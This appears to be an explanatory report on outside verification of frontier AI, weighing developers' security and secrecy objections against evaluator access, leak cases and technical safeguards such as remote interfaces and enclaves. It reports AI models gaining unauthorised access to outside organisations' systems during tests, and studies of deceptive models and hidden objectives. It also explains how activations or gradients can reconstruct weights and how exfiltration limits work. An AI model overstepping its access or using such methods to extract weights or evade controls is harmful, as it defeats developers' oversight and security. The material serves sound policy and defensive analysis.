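# AI developers' objections to outside verification: security, secrecy, cost and speed

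## What outside verification asks of an AI developer

AI developers make public claims about how safe their systems are. A developer may claim that it tested a model for dangerous abilities, that its filters stop people from using the model to plan an attack, or that its computers are secure against theft. Outside verification means someone independent of the developer checks such a claim against evidence. Since 2020, researchers have proposed many ways to do this. Developers have objected that outsiders could leak a model or its secrets, spread dangerous information, use up money and staff time, or delay a release while competitors carry on.

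If a developer says "we tested this model for dangerous abilities before we released it", an outsider who has only that statement and the finished product can do little to check it. The outsider first needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, since developers keep many at once. The same version also behaves differently once the developer changes its instructions, filters or tools, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls configuration drift.

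Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a test of weapons knowledge may show only that the model refused. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, one that has not gone through that training. They also need the developer's full results, because a company could publish only the runs that suit it, and they need enough time to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with it before its release in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives 20 business days or more as the appropriate period for most evaluations. Even a good test protects nobody if the company ignores the result,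 so a thorough outsider would also want to see the records of the release decision and talk to the people who made it.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. It borrows a scheme from safety engineering in which an argument links the evidence to the claim. If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the evidence would be test logs and scores, and the argument would be the reasons for thinking that the tests would have found the ability if the model had it. Without the argument, good scores establish little. Verification here means making a claim more or less likely, not proving it mathematically. Some claims, such as a promise to act in society's interests, are too vague to verify even in this sense.

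### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the report in the journal *Science*, confirms that it had 59 authors. Ten of them listed OpenAI as an affiliation and five listed Google, so the case for outside checks came partly from people inside the industry. According to a note on the report's title page, not every author endorsed every part.

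"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 paper, noted that more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but that outsiders had no good way to tell whether any of them kept to those principles. It argued that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technical checks behind them, not because of the manufacturer's advertising. It also argued that a company is under pressure to cut corners when it cannot tell whether its competitors are doing so, and that verifiable claims could relieve some of that pressure.

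The report recommends ten mechanisms, a word its authors use for any process, system or approach that produces evidence about a developer's behaviour:

1. third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor compares a developer's conduct with its claims or with a standard;
2. red team exercises, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its flaws;
3. bias and safety bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find and report problems;
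4. sharing of AI incidents, meaning cases in which a system caused harm or could have;
5. audit trails, or logs of the steps in building and running a system;
6. interpretability research, which tries to explain how and why a model works;
7. privacy-preserving machine learning, a family of techniques that protect the data or the model during training and use;
8. secure hardware, including secure enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor that run code on data the machine's operator cannot read;
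9. high-precision measurement of the computing power that a project uses;
10. computing power for academic researchers, so that they can test industry's claims themselves.

Auditing is the item that most directly gives outsiders access to a developer's organization, and most of the developers' objections concern it. Several of the other items would make an audit easier or less risky. Audit trails give the auditor records to examine, and encrypted computation, one of the privacy-preserving techniques, might let a developer share a sensitive model for auditing without exposing it.

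The authors called developers' concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and systems open to misuse "justifiable", but warned that these concerns become a problem when they give developers a reason to evade scrutiny. They accepted that audits cost money and have other drawbacks, including for intellectual property, and that the audited companies, the industry's largest firms or taxpayers would have to pay for them. They also pointed out that a company that reports an incident bears the public embarrassment, while everyone else learns from the failure.

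### Publishing evidence and showing it in confidence

A developer can give outsiders evidence by publishing a document or by showing it to an evaluator who has promised to keep it confidential. In the confidential process that Avin and colleagues describe, the evaluator sees the restricted information, then either vouches for the developer's claim or releases the information in anonymised or aggregated form. This lets the public learn whether the claim holds up without learning the confidential details. Companies in other industries routinely share confidential information with financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks.

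Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) publish a summary or a redacted report, and that the company's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the developer a narrow contractual right to redact sensitive material from the evaluator's report. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

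Some researchers hope to reduce what even the evaluator learns. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, uses cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Charnock, Tlaie and their co-authors list it among the promising tools, but think such tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Many objections apply mainly to only one of the two routes, publication or confidential access, but people on both sides of the argument tend to conflate them. Developers who fear bad headlines, or fear that criminals will read how to get round their filters, are worried mainly about publication. The risk of model theft depends heavily on what an evaluator can reach from a laptop and hardly at all on a published summary. The demand on staff time also comes mostly from access, since somebody has to set up the accounts and answer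 questions. Both routes raise concerns about trade secrets, but publication reveals them to everybody, while confidential access reveals them to a few people under contract.

### How much an evaluator can see

Evaluators and developers describe depth of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them. The main internals are weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Gradients show how a change in the weights would change the result, and developers use them in training.

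In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues defined three access levels that combine these degrees of access with two other things an evaluator needs, information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator can see or do with the model | What the developer explains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; try helpful-only and earlier versions; switch safety filters on and off | The model's standing instructions and tools, the broad topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
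| AL2, grey-box | See the probability of each output token (a word or part of a word); see how safety filters respond; train the model further on the evaluator's own data | Detailed methods of internal tests; non-public settings of the released system | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | See and change activations; see gradients; train the model further towards goals of the evaluator's choosing; inspect safety filters directly | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of training data, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

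Evaluators can find more when they have more access. Nobody can try every prompt, so a black-box test may miss an ability that the right wording would bring out. Such tests have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). With access to probabilities, an evaluator can make a more precise estimate from fewer trials. Training the model further, which grey-box access allows, gives a better idea of the worst it could do if misused. White-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompts alone missed, but the evidence comes from models whose weights are public. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

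Evaluators can have white-box access without a copy of the weights, and a good deal of the useful evidence is not in the model. Both points complicate the objections. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) lists "de facto white-box" access separately, under which the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for code, documentation, data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for a period with access much like an employee's, can examine this material most directly. Anthropic and OpenAI each hosted a short assessment of this kind in 2026.

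*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which indicate how far the public can rely on an audit's result. At the first, an auditor spends a few weeks or months testing a system from outside and takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the second, the auditor has months of grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, and can catch negligence and gaps between policy and practice. The third requires white-box access over several years and should reveal most concealment. The fourth is continuous and should detect deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources. Neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible when the proposal appeared.

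For the claim about dangerous abilities, an auditor at the first level could report only that a few weeks of testing had found no evidence of a given ability. An auditor at the second level could rerun a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the company had followed its release procedure. The extra confidence comes from deeper access, which developers object to.

### The objections

Developers generally do not reject outside checks in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI companies, accepts that "in appropriate contexts" third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and add independence and expertise. The disagreement is over which contexts are appropriate and how much access they require. Advocates of verification have themselves set out many of the objections, which are presented below in their strongest form.

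Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no one can recall the copy. Each additional person or machine with access to the weights therefore adds a risk of harm that no audit finding could undo. A rival with extensive access to a model's outputs can also copy its abilities without the weights, by training a new model on those outputs, a technique called distillation.

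A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An evaluator who learns how one developer selects its data or trains its models will still know it when visiting the next developer. Evaluators with unrestricted access to internal records may also find embarrassing or unlawful conduct unrelated to the question they are investigating, which could expose the company to lawsuits and damage its reputation.

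Evidence that a model is dangerous often contains findings or methods that could help someone cause serious harm. If a transcript about a pathogen or a list of working ways past the filters leaked, it could do more damage than the audit prevents. Testing can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent, because evaluators have to turn off a model's safeguards to find the worst it can do.

Few employees know enough to set up secure access and answer an evaluator's questions, and they are often already working on safety and security, so an audit takes them away from the work it is meant to check. A month of outside testing can also delay a release by a month, and the model may change substantially in that time. If checks are voluntary, a careful developer that accepts them bears the delay and can lose customers to a competitor that refuses them.

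## Whether outside access exposes model weights to theft

Outside access could let someone copy a model in four ways. An evaluator, or an intruder on a machine the evaluator uses, could copy the weights directly. Someone could distil the model from its outputs. An attacker could steal an evaluator's login details and sign in. Or the developer could leave an evaluator's account open after the work ends, and someone could keep using it.

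Copying the weights directly is the most demanding way to steal them. The thief has to gain access to a machine that holds the weights, read them, and move a very large file out of the developer's network before anyone stops the transfer. Black-box access normally allows none of these steps. White-box access may allow the first two, depending on how the developer sets it up. If the developer sends the evaluator a copy of the weights, none of the steps is necessary.

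De facto white-box access keeps the weights on the developer's servers, but the results that leave those servers can still reveal them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a paper by Stephen Casper and others that favours deeper access, warns that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect them. A small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, while results that look harmless, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights. The developer therefore has to consider every kind of result that leaves its servers. The paper suggests a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone adjudicates. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is thorough, flexible and secure at once.

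Someone can distill a model without access to its weights, using a large and varied collection of its outputs, another model to train on them, and the computing power to do so. The resulting imitation may match the original on some tasks and fall short on others. A rival that makes one saves research costs, which harms the original's developer commercially. Distillation also harms security if the imitation has dangerous abilities and lacks the original's safeguards, which is more likely if the outputs came from a helpful-only version of the model.

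The harm an intruder can do with an evaluator's stolen login details depends on the account's permissions. If the account only allows queries, the intruder can query the model and perhaps try to distil it, but cannot copy the weights without finding a further weakness. Stolen details for an account that can read the weights are far more dangerous. Forgetting to close an account mainly gives an intruder more time to use it.

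### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, set up a taskforce to map the security risks of outside evaluation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports the results, which draw on 39 experts, consulted mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants included evaluators, engineers, cybersecurity specialists and people from AI developers. Google supported the project. The paper carries a notice that its views are not necessarily Google's, but Google has an interest in how dangerous access looks because it decides how much access to grant. The paper covers only closed models, and only evaluation by companies and independent researchers, not by governments.

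They sort the risks into seven categories. Model theft means that an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model, such as a planted backdoor, while a jailbreak or safety bypass gets round the safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure happens without an adversary. Credential compromise covers stolen logins, and access persistence covers accounts left open. The authors call both "cross-cutting" because they make other attacks easier. They list weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, separately as a possible outcome.

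The matrix sets eight kinds of access against these risks. A rating of High means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. Medium means that the access helps in a meaningful way without being the main mechanism, and Low means that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for theft itself and for the two cross-cutting risks:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
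|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | Medium | High |
| System settings | Not applicable | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tools and connected systems | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
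| Computing infrastructure | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation results the least. For theft alone, they rate only the ability to read internals High, and the ability to change them Medium. The ability to change internals ranks highest overall because someone could use it to plant hidden behaviour or strip out safeguards, which is a serious danger but not theft. They rate queries Medium for theft mostly because of distillation, though they also cite 2024 work in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted part of a commercial language model.

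Half of the matrix's rows have no rating for theft. Test results, training data and system settings make up much of what an auditor wants to see, and according to the matrix, none of them provides a route to the weights. The risk of weight theft is therefore a poor reason to refuse to show an auditor a test report. A developer may have other reasons to withhold such material, since the matrix rates training data High for capability reconstruction and evaluation results High for accidental exposure.

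The paper describes its ratings as indicative and open to reclassification, and some of the threats as hypothetical. The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. They describe how much a kind of access would help an attacker and don't estimate how often attacks happen. A developer could therefore use the matrix to compare kinds of access, but not to work out how likely a theft is. The paper's tables also disagree in places. The matrix marks theft "not applicable" to training data, while another table links the two because the data may help someone replicate the model. That other table also lists stolen credentials among the risks of access to tools and connected systems, where the matrix has no rating.

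### What has leaked so far

The clearest case of weights leaking through outsiders is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023. Meta reviewed applications from researchers case by case and let the researchers it approved download the weights. Within days, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anybody could download them. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the largest of the four models had 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 130 gigabytes, little enough to fit on an ordinary portable drive.

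A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Hurel and colleagues use LLaMA as their example of accidental exposure, although somebody uploaded the files on purpose. In June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive that the company "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted those researchers. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers query the model over the internet or run it in a restricted environment that Meta controlled.

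The LLaMA leak is a weak precedent for refusing evaluators access, because every approved researcher had a separate copy of the weights and Meta could not watch what people did with the files or take them back. The leak is strong evidence against handing out copies to a large group. But it is little help in estimating how often weights would leak if evaluators worked under supervision on the developer's own machines, since Meta had not arranged that.

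The nearest case involving model evaluation occurred in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations, to test and secure their own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a small group in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's reporters saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic models, and found the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment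 or affected its own systems.

This was a credential compromise involving a model that Anthropic had tried hard to restrict. The reports describe people using the model, but none mentions copied weights. They also do not name the contractor, whose work "evaluating" models could be anything from safety testing to rating answers. The group had reportedly been using the model regularly since its release, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Anthropic could close the account, whereas Meta had no way to recall LLaMA. If the contractor's credentials had also given access to the weights, the group might have been able to make a permanent copy.

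Contractors have been careless in smaller ways too. Hurel and colleagues mention one that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone on the internet. Business Insider reported the lapse in July 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had misused the contents.

A limited search of news coverage up to October 2026 found no report of anyone stealing weights through a safety evaluator. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few security incidents and, as Hurel and colleagues point out, no comprehensive system for reporting them exists. Evaluators have also had little opportunity to copy the weights of closed models, because as of January 2026 none was known to have had white-box access to them.

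### How long the weights take to leave

The size of a large model gives the developer some protection, if it controls how fast data can leave. As an illustration, take a model with a trillion parameters and store each at 8 bits. The file is 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Suppose that the developer limits all traffic out of the machines that hold the weights to 1 megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

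Without the limit, on a connection a thousand times faster, the same transfer would take a little over two hours.

An evaluation of 20 business days lasts four weeks. In that time, somebody who used the whole limit day and night could take about 300 gigabytes, or 30 percent of the file. They would need another two months of access to take the rest, which they could have if nobody remembered to close their account. An expiry date on every evaluator's credentials, one of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, therefore protects the weights more than it might seem to.

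The limit of one megabit per second would barely inconvenience an evaluator who works with text, because it allows roughly 50 pages of plain text through every second. It would restrict white-box work much more. If a single layer of the model produces 10,000 activations of 16 bits each for every token, the limit lets through that layer's activations for about six tokens per second. An evaluator who wanted to study millions of tokens would have to analyse them on the developer's machines and take away only the results. The limit would also slow down anyone trying to reconstruct the weights from other numbers, because recovering the whole model would require taking out at least roughly as much information as the model contains.

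The calculation depends on assumptions that a real thief would try to break: that the limit covers every way out of those machines, including the connections the developer's own staff use for maintenance, that nobody can walk out with a drive, and that somebody would notice weeks of constant traffic and act on it. A model stored at 4 bits per parameter would take half as long to copy out.

The limit does not protect against distillation. At 1 megabit per second, an evaluator could download more than 100 million pages of text in four weeks, far more than any evaluator would have reason to collect. To prevent distillation, a developer has to limit the number of queries and monitor their content. A general statement that outside access "risks model theft" obscures the fact that a measure can work well against one way of copying a model and be useless against another.

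### Evaluators compared with employees

The developer's own employees can already leak the weights, so what matters is how much evaluators add to that risk. Suppose that 1,000 employees can reach the weights and that each has the same small chance, *p*, of leaking them in a given year. Their combined risk is about 1,000*p*. Six evaluators, each three times as likely to leak as an employee, would add 6 × 3*p*, or 18*p*, which raises the insider risk by 1.8 percent. Even if each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak, the rise would be only 6 percent.

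These figures, which make the objection look very weak, cover only the risk from an evaluator's people. An evaluator also has computers, accounts and a network, which someone could break into without any of those people doing anything wrong. If *s* is the yearly chance that the weights leak through the evaluator's systems, the total added risk is 18*p* + *s*, and the systems add more risk than the people if *s* is larger than 18*p*.

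That threshold is low. If the employees' combined risk is 1 percent a year, then 18*p* is 0.018 percent, or about 1 in 5,600. If the evaluators' firm has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights through its systems, the total insider risk rises by 11.8 percent. At 0.5 percent, it rises by 51.8 percent, and the six people account for only 1.8 points of that. If the six evaluators come from separate firms, each with its own systems, the risk from all six firms' systems must be added.

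The baseline should also include the chance that someone breaks into the developer's systems directly. If that is 4 percent a year, the total risk without evaluators is about 5 percent, and an evaluator with a 0.5 percent systems risk raises it by about a tenth. Developers also expose information by mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about Mythos early through a misconfigured content management system, and later that month exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Judging by that account, neither mistake involved a model's weights, but both suggest that the risk without evaluators is well above zero.

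All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of *p* or *s*. But the exercise shows that the risk depends heavily on where the weights are kept and how secure the evaluator's systems are, and little on the number of evaluators. If the evaluator holds a copy, *s* is the chance of a break-in at an organisation that may have far fewer security staff than the developer. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, *s* is the probability that someone takes over an evaluator's account multiplied by the probability that the account can be used to reach the weights. The Mythos case suggests that people do take over such accounts, so the developer has to keep the second probability very small, which is the aim of on-site work and secure enclaves.

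An evaluator's security can also fail when no one is trying to steal anything. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* summarises a review in which Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, where its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six took place in the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator. The summary reports no loss of weights, but the incidents are still relevant to *s* because they show a security failure in an evaluator's environment that had nothing to do with the loyalty of its staff.

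Financial auditors see confidential records under non-disclosure agreements, professional standards and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and his co-authors argue that enforcing similar rules for AI auditors could make the risk of leaks comparable to the risk from employees. They add that employees may pose a greater risk in one respect, because developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors, and those researchers take what they know with them.

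The point about recruitment is reasonable, but it concerns know-how, which belongs with trade secrets. It does little to answer the objection about weights, since nobody can memorize a trillion parameters and take them to a new job. The legal comparison also has a weakness, which Casper and his co-authors partly acknowledge. A developer can dismiss an employee or withhold pay, but it is unclear whether it could give evaluators equally strong reasons to follow its rules without help from the law. The financial model relies on regulators and professional standards that AI evaluation mostly lacks. Even trustworthy evaluators would add to the number of people with access, so a risk "comparable" to an employee's would still raise the total. As the calculation shows, the increase would be small for a handful of evaluators.

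### Evaluators compared with customers

Paying customers can already query a developer's released models, so anyone who wants to distil one can open a customer account and doesn't need an evaluator's. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used extensive automated querying to distil its models. Hurel and colleagues describe the allegation as misuse of OpenAI's ordinary commercial interface, not a break-in. For black-box testing of a model already on sale, this seems to be a good answer to the objection. The evaluator adds only a few accounts to a very large number, and the developer knows who holds those few.

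Even carefully chosen customers can be a security problem. David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies in the restricted Mythos release probably had access to the model, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. A developer that accepts access by thousands of outsiders at partner companies cannot consistently treat the same access for a few evaluators as an unacceptable risk.

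The comparison with customers fails when evaluators get more access than customers do. A helpful-only version of the model gives answers that no customer can obtain. An imitator could also learn more per query from token probabilities or the model's unedited reasoning than from the finished text. Hurel and colleagues propose contracts that forbid evaluators to log outputs in the way that distillation would require, and rules for how evaluators store and delete transcripts. Otherwise, someone who stole an evaluator's archive could use it as a training set. The comparison also cannot help assess the risk of letting an outsider read the weights, since customers cannot read them at all.

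Evaluators may also test a model weeks before any customer can use it, and these unreleased models are often the ones whose theft would do the most harm. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot ranks its Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but claims that it beats some advanced closed models at certain tasks. A criminal who steals an older closed model may therefore gain little over what is already free. They would gain much more from an unreleased model that is well ahead of the free ones, and the developer might not yet know what that model can do.

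## Ways to check a model without handing it over

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model without holding a copy of it. The developer can offer less access but more queries, run the evaluator's white-box tests on its own servers, put the model and the tests together in a secure enclave, or prove a result with cryptography. These methods differ in how much they slow the work down and how much the evaluator must still trust the developer's account of what happened.

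### Asking for less access

The simplest protection is to grant an auditor no more access than the audit requires. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor with less access can make up for it with more data (queries to the model) or more computing power. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the information available to the auditor to estimate the answer to the audit question. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and its level of access to the model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added a numerical score or probabilities for the answer, and then the activations of the hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output.

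One task was to estimate the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. With probes of moderate size or larger, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor checking this kind of fairness therefore has little reason to ask for that access.

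The results were very different when the probe had to catch a cheating developer, who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to another input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only the model's yes or no scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Adding the numerical score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average, adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by a further 0.06, and adding the layer closest to the input raised it by another 0.05. The probe therefore needed this extra access to beat guesswork, but even with all of it the average was only about 0.69, which is far from reliable.

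In the task closest to current safety work, a probe had to detect lies by four language models with public weights, of 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. This is fairly good news for developers, who could grant access to that one layer and withhold the rest.

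The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where models answered differently under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance, and access to more of the model made the results worse. So the experiment makes a good case for some internal access, but a weaker one when the auditor doesn't know what kind of deception to look for. The small classifiers took only five inputs each, so the figures for the first two tasks are not estimates for a large language model. A better probe might also perform better with the same access.

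The experiment did not vary access to weights or training data, but Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and others that did. A team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective hidden in the model, while the team that could only query it did not. This result supports giving auditors deeper access, although it does not show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

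People have used ordinary queries to extract training data and distil models, but 3,000 transcripts are few compared with the automated querying that worries developers. The main weakness of limited access is that the evaluator cannot tell where an answer came from. Even internal data help only if they are genuine. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder for a developer to fake than a single output, but the auditor would need a good probe and many samples to detect the fakes.

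### Running white-box tests on the developer's servers

A remote white-box interface lets an evaluator study a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's server. The evaluator sends prompts along with instructions, such as "record the activations of layer 40 while the model answers". The server runs the model, takes the measurements and, ideally, does the analysis too. A filter then checks the size and type of the results before they go to the evaluator, who gets no copy of the weights and no general login to the server.

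Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an interface of this kind. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes its design and a test. An evaluator can record the model's activations and steer the model by changing them as it runs. The evaluator can also see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token, and calculate how small changes in the input would affect the output. Controls restrict and monitor outgoing data. The test used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies activations using small pieces of code, called hooks, attached to the model's layers.

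#### How results can reveal the weights

Some of these measurements contain enough information to work out the weights. Much of what a model does is to multiply a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W*, which gives a new list, *y* = *Wx*. Suppose that each list has 10,000 numbers, so that *W* holds 100 million weights. An evaluator records *x* and *y* for 10,000 tokens, which is less than 20 pages of text, and arranges the lists as the columns of two square matrices, *X* and *Y*. Provided that no column of *X* is a combination of the others, it follows from *Y* = *WX* that

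*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

The evaluator has now calculated 100 million weights without permission to read any of them. Rounding errors in real activations would make the result approximate, but a thief may not need an exact copy.

Gradients can reveal weights more directly. The gradient of the first number in *y* with respect to *x* is the first row of *W*. If an interface lets evaluators request such gradients for any layer, they can recover that layer's matrix one row at a time, even without a command for downloading weights.

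In this case, a cap on outgoing data protects the model as a whole, but an evaluator could still extract one weight matrix in about an hour. The two matrices in the example contain 200 million numbers, or 3.2 billion bits at 16 bits each. Sending them would take about 53 minutes at the limit of 1 megabit per second used in the earlier example. A trillion-parameter model has as many weights as 10,000 matrices of this size, so copying all of it this way would take about a year.

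Sending out summaries is safer. The lie-detection probes of Goyal and colleagues needed only 256 numbers per reply from each hidden layer, averaged over the whole reply. For one layer and 3,000 replies, that comes to 768,000 numbers (about 1.5 megabytes), less than one percent as many as in the single matrix above. If the probe ran on the developer's server, only one score per reply would have to leave. But summaries would frustrate an evaluator who is exploring and does not yet know which ones to ask for. White-box access is most useful for this exploratory work, so limiting evaluators to a fixed set of summaries would lose part of the benefit.

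#### The slowdown from the measuring tools

Hooks slow a model down even without encryption. A graphics processor (GPU) normally waits for another chip, the CPU, to send it each operation, and producing one token takes hundreds of operations. To save time, software for running language models records the whole sequence once and replays it for each token. Hooks do not run during a replay, so vllm-lens has to turn the recording off. In one comparison McCann-Sayles and Verma report, apparently on a smaller test model, this raised the running time from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, a factor of 3.5. They suggest turning the recording off only for layers with hooks, but nobody had yet built this into the tool.

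A factor of 3.5 is tolerable for an evaluation, which uses little computing power compared with serving millions of customers. The bigger weakness of a remote interface is that the developer controls the machine. The evaluator cannot tell whether the server ran the right model or returned the real activations. The developer can also read every prompt, so it could train a later version on the test questions, deliberately or by accident.

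### Putting the model and the tests in an enclave

A secure enclave can hide both the weights from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the owner of the machine cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of all the software in the enclave, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters that software. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. This process, called attestation, lets each side learn what will happen to its data before sending any.

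Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how two organisations can use this for a safety test:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares the test prompts and the code for the test.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on rented cloud machines. Doing so gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
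3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of the software that both agreed to use.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can first give the other a mock version of its model or test to practise on.
5. Both sides upload their files through encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only after both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipient and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

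Approving the code is hard because it may contain trade secrets. The developer may not want the evaluator to see how the model works, and the evaluator may not want the developer to see the scoring method. Trask and his co-authors let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that multiplies matrices but not one that sends data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot send the prompts elsewhere, even without knowing what the code does.

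#### From GPT-2 to Gemini

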